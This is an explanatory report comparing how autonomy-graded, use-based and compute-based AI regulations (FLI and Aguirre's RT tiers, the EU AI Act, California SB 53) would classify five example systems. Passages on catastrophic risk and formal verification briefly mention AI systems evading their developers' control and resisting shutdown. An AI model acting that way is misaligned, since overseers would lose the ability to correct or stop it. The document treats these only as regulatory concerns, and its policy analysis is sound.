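# Five AI systems classified under autonomy-graded, use-based and compute-based rules

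## Three ways to sort AI systems, and five systems to sort

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI products into classes and attaches heavier legal duties to the classes that lawmakers consider more dangerous. Laws and proposals use three main criteria: how independently a system acts, what people use it for, and how much computation its developer used to train it. The same product often ranks high on one criterion and low on another. A driverless taxi makes its own driving decisions, yet training it may have taken a small fraction of the computation used to train a chatbot that acts only when someone types a question.

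### What a tier does

The argument for tiers is that rules should be proportionate to risk. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, compares its proposed tiers to the five-step American classification of drugs. It remarks that nobody would want nuclear reactors tested in the same category as sandwiches. Most AI falls well below the upper tiers. According to the European Commission, when officials were preparing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, their working estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

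A tier has no effect unless it carries a duty. One of the mildest duties is registration, which lets an authority know that a system exists and who is responsible for it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to register them in an EU database, manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. For sensitive uses such as hiring, these duties start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that the law firm DLA Piper describes in *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

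An audit goes further, because outsiders examine the system itself. FLI wants auditors to attack a system both through its ordinary inputs and with access to its internals. Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's approval before proceeding. FLI proposes something close to this for the most capable systems it would still allow. A national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Regulators can also demand a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

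Tiers can also change who is liable after an accident. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre argues against building artificial general intelligence. The essay's *Appendixes* propose strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, so that its makers would pay for harm even if no one had been careless. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it used little enough computation.

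*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules in five jurisdictions, distinguishes duties that apply before deployment from remedies that injured people seek afterwards. To get a remedy, injured people usually have to prove both causation and fault, and the opacity of AI makes both hard to prove. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the injured person still has to show that the system caused the harm. That remaining burden is one reason lawmakers find duties before deployment attractive.

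### Models and systems

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, with its tools, interface and purpose. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models.

Everyday usage and many laws blur the distinction between AI models and AI systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, gathered definitions from laws, standards and academic papers, and found 83 for AI systems and related terms and 43 for models. They propose a distinction based on training, in which a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the exact specification of how those numbers turn an input into an output. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers attached to an existing network, is therefore part of the model, while the interface and any database in which the product looks up documents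 are part of the system. The AI Act similarly treats models as components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems (Recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Where the line falls can decide who owes a duty and whether a remedy works. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing OpenAI's use of personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. As Sun and colleagues note, the model may already have absorbed the data, and a remedy aimed at the service would not have removed that data from the model.

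In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers over AlienChat, a chatbot app they had built on another company's language model. They argued that the model could already produce explicit content, but the court pointed to their own design choices, including changes to the model's standing instructions and safety constraints.

Compute-based rules classify models, because a training run produces a model, while use-based rules classify systems, because a model on its own has no settled purpose. Autonomy-graded rules can classify either, and their drafters do not always say which they mean. FLI's examples include both GPT-4, which is a model, and autonomous vehicles, which are systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also confuses the distinction by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system" (AGORA, *California SB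 53 September 2025*, 2025).

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. The European Commission says that an agent will typically be an AI system with at least one general-purpose AI model inside it, and that the rules for each apply. In the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

### The three kinds of scheme

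An autonomy-graded scheme puts systems in higher tiers the more they act without human involvement. Some schemes also consider generality and competence, as FLI's proposal does with its tiers from RT-0 to RT-4. The rationale is that a person who approves each step can catch a mistake, and a machine that acts alone removes that check. Many legal texts mention autonomy without grading by it. The EU definition of an AI system, for example, includes the words "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats these words as one element of the definition, but a more autonomous system does not move up a class for that reason alone. Autonomy matters more for the underlying models, where the Commission says it can be decisive when officials designate a model as posing systemic risk.

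A use-based scheme assigns AI systems to tiers by the purpose or product they serve, such as hiring or driving. Much of the AI Act works this way. It bans some practices, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and it puts sensitive uses and certain regulated products in its high-risk class. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. The argument for sorting by use is that the same technique can have minor consequences in one setting and serious ones in another. A program that ranks songs may share most of its code with one that ranks job applicants. The weakness is that someone has to anticipate the uses, and the Commission must review the list of sensitive ones every year.

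A compute-based scheme assigns models to tiers by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU sets a threshold at 10^25 operations and California sets one at 10^26. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

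A single law can contain more than one scheme. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* recounts that the first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, focused on applications. The rules for general-purpose models came later.

### Training compute and FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

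FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a machine performs each second. A cluster of chips running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The two units are easy to confuse. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the threshold in a US executive order, since revoked, in operations per second, although the order's threshold for models was a total number of operations.

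The total also depends on which computation the law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on extra data), reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a wider count that also includes data preparation and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model's total would include the computation used to train the large one, so a model that can run on modest hardware could have a very large training total.

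### The five test cases

Five systems with fixed specifications serve as the test cases for all three kinds of scheme.

1. A frontier chat assistant. A large company trained the general-purpose model inside it with more than 10^26 FLOP and offers the assistant to the public. It comes in two configurations. One only holds conversations. The other can also browse the web and run code. Both use the same trained parameters.

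2. A coding agent. A small firm started from an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify. The model has 32 billion parameters, and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which a language model's text is divided. The firm fine-tuned the model for programming and built software around it that lets it edit files, run programs and carry on for hours unattended.

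3. A protein-design model and a board-game player. The protein model proposes new proteins for a laboratory to make. The game player chooses moves in games such as chess and Go. Each outperforms any human at its own task and does nothing else.

4. A hiring screener. A vendor sells employers software that ranks job applicants. It can reject an applicant automatically, before anyone has read the application.

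5. A robotaxi. It carries paying passengers on public roads with no human driver or safety attendant in the car.

Some of the specifications isolate a single fact. The two versions of the chat assistant share a model, so any difference in how a scheme treats them must come from the system rather than the model. The assistant also fits the EU label "general-purpose AI system". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100* applies this label to a system that can serve a variety of purposes because it includes a general-purpose model.

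The protein model and the game player also make a pair, because both are narrow AI and both are better than people at their tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task or a few very similar ones. The two systems differ in the harm their outputs can do, since only a protein can do damage, once a laboratory has made it.

### Catastrophic risk

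SB 53 supplies a harm line with numbers in it. The statute, in AGORA's copy, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of three things:

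- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

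The number 50 is arbitrary. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The words "single incident" probably affect the definition more than the number does, because they exclude harm that accumulates. A hiring screener that wrongly rejected a million people over several years would do great damage but not meet the threshold, and deaths in separate road crashes would not be counted together.

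SB 53 limits its definition of catastrophic risk to frontier models, so under the statute a small model cannot pose one. Because that restriction would prejudge any comparison between large and small systems, the working measure for the five test cases drops it but keeps the scale. Here, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm ranging from roughly dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage in one incident up to loss of human control, whatever kind of AI contributes to it.

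Loss of control would be well above the statutory threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. SB 53 lists evasion of control among its three causes but has no higher severity level, so an escaped model that killed 60 people before engineers shut it down would count the same as one that nobody could ever shut down.

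A missed system is one that could contribute to catastrophic harm but that a scheme places in a tier with no relevant duty. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

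## How autonomy-graded tiers are assigned

The tiers RT-0 to RT-4 exist in two versions, both proposals rather than law. FLI published the first in its safety standards in February 2025. In March, Aguirre included a slightly different table in Appendix D of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he describes as his own opinion, compatible with FLI's position but not a statement of it.

Either version works as a three-step procedure:

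1. Judge whether the system has strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. Each answer is yes or no.
2. Count the yeses. A system with none is in RT-0, and a system with all three is in RT-3.
3. Check the computation. More than 10^27 FLOP for training, or more than 10^20 FLOP/s while running, puts the system in RT-4.

### The three properties

FLI defines each property in a sentence and adds examples on both sides of the line.

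| Property | Definition | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong autonomy | Can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention | Autonomous vehicles and robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Strong generality | Has a wide scope of application, performs tasks its developers did not specifically train it for, and has significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles, image generators |
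| Strong intelligence | Matches human experts on the tasks it does best; a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

FLI classifies three systems itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats any human at its task but is neither autonomous nor general, so it scores one and falls in RT-1. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in RT-1. It was general enough to attempt almost anything, but it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. The later o3 model was both general and expert, which put it in RT-2.

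General systems must meet a higher standard to count as strong intelligence. A narrow program only has to match experts at one task, so an ordinary chess program qualifies, but GPT-4 does not because it did not reach expert level across a broad range of tasks.

FLI counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strongly general, presumably because one learning algorithm could master many games. But each trained copy plays only the game it trained on, so someone classifying the trained model rather than the algorithm would probably call it narrow and assign it RT-1 instead of RT-2.

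Counting also makes the three properties interchangeable. A mediocre trading bot and AlphaFold each score one point, although they could do very different kinds of damage. A system that falls just short of all three thresholds scores zero and has no duties. Aguirre does allow some especially risky uses, such as expert virology, to move a system to a higher tier.

### What each tier requires

The duties before training are the same in both versions. The duties before deployment differ.

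| Tier | Before training | Before deployment, FLI | Before deployment, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | None | None |
| RT-1 | None | Safety audits by national authorities | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Registration with the developer's national authority | Official approval of a company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm | Official approval of a safety case with the same kind of bound, plus independent audits |
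| RT-3 | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal verification that the system meets required specifications | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk and meeting required specifications |
| RT-4 | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | Same ban | Same ban |

A developer registers only with its home authority, but deployment needs clearance everywhere people can use the system. A product on sale in thirty countries could need thirty approvals.

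FLI models RT-2 on the American nuclear industry, where a company must submit a study estimating the yearly risk of a meltdown at below one in a million, and government-appointed experts must approve it. The RT-3 specifications cover cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre adds alignment with human values to this list.

### Where the two versions part

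The most consequential difference is in the wording of the autonomy test. FLI counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight. Aguirre also counts a system that "can easily be made to perform" them.

FLI's treatment of o3 suggests that a general, expert-level model in a product that only answers questions belongs in RT-2. Under Aguirre's wording, whoever classifies the product must also estimate how much work it would take to give the model tools and a loop in which it keeps acting on its own results. If a competent engineer could do that in an afternoon, the product is in RT-3, even if it has never taken an action.

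Few general, expert-level systems would then stay in RT-2. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn autonomous. He suggests training models to have weak planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Yet he lists GPT-4 among systems without strong autonomy, which fits badly with his own definition because researchers had already built Voyager on GPT-4 in 2023, an agent that explored the game Minecraft by itself.

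The versions also describe RT-4 differently. FLI's table puts every system over the compute cap in RT-4. Aguirre's reserves the tier for any model that "also exceeds" the cap, which could mean that the model must first qualify for RT-3. On that reading, a passive model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP is in RT-4 under FLI's table but stays in RT-2 under Aguirre's. The model would not be banned if a government adopted only Aguirre's table, but it would be if the government adopted his whole plan, because elsewhere in the essay he proposes a hard limit on the computation behind any AI output.

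Because of the limit on running speed, a model can change tiers without being retrained. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips deliver 10^18 FLOP/s when running a model, so the cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips. An operator that used more than that to produce one stream of outputs would move an existing model into RT-4.

FLI requires formal verification for RT-3, meaning a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The proof would have to show, among other things, that the system will never resist being switched off. Aguirre writes that such proofs are possible now for quite short programs and simple properties, and FLI expects them to become practical once AI systems can write verifiable code to replace neural networks. Until then, a company could not get a large neural network approved under FLI's version. Aguirre would accept a safety case based on test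 results and risk estimates, though he still expects it to guarantee a bound on the risk.

That difference makes the third yes-or-no judgment matter more, though it does not move any system between tiers. Under FLI's version, a finding of strong autonomy can make a product that would otherwise need a risk assessment illegal to sell. Developers would have a strong reason to argue that their systems are passive, and FLI's narrower definition of autonomy makes that easier to argue.

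At the bottom of the scale, FLI's rules as written are stricter than Aguirre's. FLI's RT-1 audit has no exception for harmless systems, so a superhuman chess app would need an audit in every country where people can play it. Aguirre makes the requirements depend on "risk and use", which exempts the chess app but adds a use-based judgement to the scheme.

### The liability rules

Aguirre argues that legislatures could enact his strict liability rule sooner than they could set up a licensing agency. Creating or operating a system with all three properties would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like transporting explosives. End users would not be liable, but liability among the responsible parties would be joint and several, which means that an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This suits AI products because one company may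 train a model, another adapt it and a third host it.

Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system.

Any one of five safe harbours returns a developer to fault-based liability:

- **Low compute.** Training and running the system stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s.
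- **Weak.** The system performs below expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, and its developer designed and trained it for those.
- **Passive.** Even after modest modification, it has very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without direct human involvement.
- **Guaranteed safe.** The developer can prove that it is safe and controllable, or a risk analysis shows negligible expected harm.

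Credible estimates are enough for the compute safe harbour. The other safe harbours require a safety case and approval from an agency or an accredited auditor. A self-driving car would qualify as narrow and remain under existing vehicle regulation.

The safe harbours do not exactly match the tiers. A small model with all three strong properties would be in RT-3, where its developer needs approval before training, but would escape strict liability because of its low compute. Competence is also judged on the model's best tasks for the tiers but on the system's intended tasks for liability. A shopping assistant built on an expert-level model might therefore be strongly intelligent for the tiers but "weak" for liability.

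### Scales with more than two steps

FLI and Aguirre use a single threshold for autonomy. Several groups of researchers have proposed finer scales, mostly to help people design and compare AI agents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user. The paper names five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with a single agent. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools and is assigned to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

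- **L1, operator.** The user plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries.
- **L2, collaborator.** User and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent does most of the work and asks for advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
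- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

As of June 2025, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3, the coding agent Devin at L4 and Voyager at L5.

These levels alone are a poor guide to danger, and Feng and colleagues do not offer them as one. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing else. They also point out that an L4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval carries about the same risk as an L5 agent that needs no click. The levels don't necessarily measure human oversight either, because their definition allows the user to be another AI. An L1 agent under close direction could therefore have no human overseeing it.

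Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use six levels in *Position*: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert and as an agent. These roles describe the AI rather than the user, so a "consultant" is a machine on this scale but a person on the other. Capability is rated separately by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by generality, either narrow or general. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users can choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues think full autonomy is likely to need a general system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on most tasks.

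Morris and colleagues' examples conflict with FLI's. For "AI as an expert", the second-highest level, they cite using AI for scientific discoveries such as protein folding. FLI classes AlphaFold, the best-known protein-folding system, as not autonomous. Morris and colleagues consider who leads the scientific work, while FLI considers whether the program acts in the world by itself.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They adapt their autonomy scale from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, from a simulation, through settings where humans carry out the agent's suggestions, to the physical world. Goal complexity rises as an agent handles more subgoals and trade-offs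 between them. Generality runs from a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. They profile four real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, conversation only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

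AlphaGo and Claude receive the same autonomy rating. AlphaGo chooses every move in a game without help, and Claude can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. They differ in efficacy, because AlphaGo can affect only the game.

Claude and AlphaGo tie, so no cut-off on the autonomy scale alone can include the assistant that can operate a computer and exclude the Go program. This makes the scores hard to convert into FLI's yes or no. If strong autonomy began at 4, the Waymo car would qualify but Claude would not. If it began at 3, both Claude and AlphaGo would qualify.

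Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not combine the scores into a tier. They suggest that oversight should increase with autonomy, from periodic review at level 1 to continuous monitoring and a way to override the system at level 4. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, reliably aligned and limited in what it can do.

### Whether anyone can measure autonomy

A trained model has no fixed level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same. This complicates the RT scheme, in which registration and approval come before training, when nobody may yet know what products will use the model.

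A system's autonomy also depends on how people use it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. Experienced users also more often let the agent proceed without individual approval. Anthropic concludes that existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

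Aguirre's wording offers one way to address this. If the test is what people can easily make a system do, its current settings matter much less, and Anthropic's finding becomes a reason to prefer his version over FLI's. But "easily" needs a definition. The result would differ between a professional developer and a casual user, and for an open-weight model the relevant person is the most skilled one who downloads it. Morris and colleagues would similarly judge artificial general intelligence by potential rather than deployment, partly because testers can then examine dangerous abilities in a sealed environment. They do not apply this principle to autonomy, which they treat as a choice about how people and machines work together.

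By contrast, Feng and colleagues tie the classification to one configuration of an agent. A developer would submit its agent to an independent body with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and then issue an "autonomy certificate" for that model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment. This works for a company that sells a finished product and wants to keep its certificate, but it does little to stop a stranger from downloading an open-weight model and removing the approval step.

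Both answers still need a way to measure autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in 2025 that the field had no standard one. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that researchers had not agreed on what an agent is. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses a model's control over its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent also found no standard set of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and have started one.

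Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers set a pass mark and run the agent on a series of tasks without help. If it passes, it is L5. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. An agent designed to wait for permission would stall in the first round, so the result reflects design as well as skill. But it also depends on the tasks and the pass mark, so the same agent could be L5 on easy work and L2 on hard work.

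In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's code rather than run the agent. They score the software that turns a model into an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows, and demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. They present this as cheaper and less risky than testing agents in operation. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check but object that code does not show how users and agents actually interact. The method also requires access to the deployer's software, which does not exist while a model is still in training.

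The lack of a precise measure of autonomy matters less for a yes-or-no test than for a five-step scale. A taxi with no driver is clearly strongly autonomous, and an image classifier clearly is not. General assistants and coding tools whose users can switch approvals on and off are harder to judge, and the answer may decide whether they are placed in RT-2 or RT-3. Aguirre's safe harbours address some of this doubt by requiring the developer to prove that a system is passive, but he leaves the definition of "passive" to standards that companies, non-profits and government agencies have yet to write.

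## How use-based tiers are assigned

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by what its provider, the company that puts it on the market, says the system is for. Classification does not require anyone to measure the system's autonomy. The same program can fall into two different classes if two companies sell it for different purposes.

The provider works through a sequence of questions, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out as a checklist. With the bans added at the start and the disclosure rules at the end, the sequence is:

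1. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and does the law require an outside body to check that product before sale (Article 6(1) and Annex I)?
3. Does Annex III list the system's use?
4. If so, does an exception in Article 6(3) take it out of the high-risk class?
5. Does Article 50 require any disclosure?

A system is high-risk if the answer to both parts of question 2 is yes, or if the answer to question 3 is yes and no exception applies. Article 50 can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. If every answer is no, almost the only obligation left is a general duty to support staff's AI literacy.

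The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so these systems are not assigned a tier. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both exemptions. Although the Act is organised around how AI is used, the military exemption leaves out some of the most dangerous uses.

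### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education;
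- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places;
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

Several of the bans have exceptions that also depend on purpose. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain this exception in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* as a balancing of interests, in which the intrusion is just as great but a legitimate purpose moves the system from the banned class to the high-risk one.

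The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, differs from most of the Act because it can apply based on what a system is able to do, whatever its declared purpose. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers any system whose design or capabilities make that output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The provider of an image generator advertised for shop catalogues could therefore break the law without mentioning nudity.

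### Regulated products

Annex I lists EU product safety laws covering medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery, cars and aircraft, among other things. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system must meet two conditions to be high-risk by this route. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale.

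An AI system is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two household examples. Software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. Software that plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

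Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, put much of this distinction into law. Systems used only for convenience, performance or non-safety quality control are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Outside assessments that a product needs only for reasons such as radio interference also do not count under the amendment.

A high-risk product may still be exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers are supposed to put equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

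### Listed uses

Annex III covers uses that may be unrelated to product safety. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, lists the annex's eight areas. The examples come from the annex itself.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, scoring exams |
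| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, monitoring of workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for benefits, credit scoring, pricing of health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges interpret the law, influencing how people vote |

A system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. A program that plans a school's lunch menus is used in education, but the annex does not list menu planning.

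Article 6 can apply to a system that does not make the final decision, as long as it could materially influence the outcome. A credit score can do that even when a bank employee signs every refusal. Under FLI's autonomy test, however, the employee's review would count strongly in the system's favour.

### Exceptions, and how profiling cancels them

A provider can take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) recognises four situations, which Recital 53 of the Act illustrates:

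- **Narrow procedural task.** The system sorts incoming documents into categories or spots duplicates.
- **Improving finished human work.** It polishes the language of a document that someone has already written.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** It checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern, without replacing the marks unless a person reviews them properly.
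- **Preparatory task.** It translates or indexes files that a person will then assess.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. A tool that checks whether a benefits application has all its attachments could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If it also predicts which applicants are likely to be dishonest, it is high-risk, even if that prediction is only a small part of the official's work.

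Translation products built on the same model can be classified differently depending on their use. A travel app that translates menus is outside Annex III. If an asylum office uses the same software to translate applicants' documents, that use is listed in Annex III, but the software probably qualifies for the exemption for preparatory tasks. Adding a feature that rates each applicant's credibility makes it high-risk.

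The provider decides whether an exception applies, and no authority has to agree beforehand. The provider must document its reasoning, register the system in the EU database and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. In its draft guidelines, the Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly because the exceptions limit rules meant to protect fundamental rights.

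Providers cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless-looking pieces. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines treat connected components, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system. A part can stay outside the class only if it is truly separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

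### What a high-risk provider must do

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the main requirements. In outline, a provider must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse;
- check the quality of training and test data, including for bias;
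- keep technical documentation and make the system log events automatically;
- give customers clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- complete a conformity assessment before sale, then monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Providers must also register systems with Annex III uses, with special arrangements for some sensitive ones. Organisations that use high-risk systems have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

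For most of Annex III, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it. The Act's rules for its highest lawful class are therefore more lenient at the point of sale than those for FLI's RT-2, which requires official approval. The Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but doesn't define that level numerically.

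### When the duties start

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation. The research service's page, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal records a Parliament vote on 16 June, a Council decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July, with publication on 24 July and entry into force three days later. The Parliament's press release also dates the vote to June and gives the result as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

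The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament research service reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

Systems already on the market get a further concession. A provider that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant start date can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For a stable product, the concession could last for years, but companies that often revise their software may lose it quickly. The concession also gives companies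 a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

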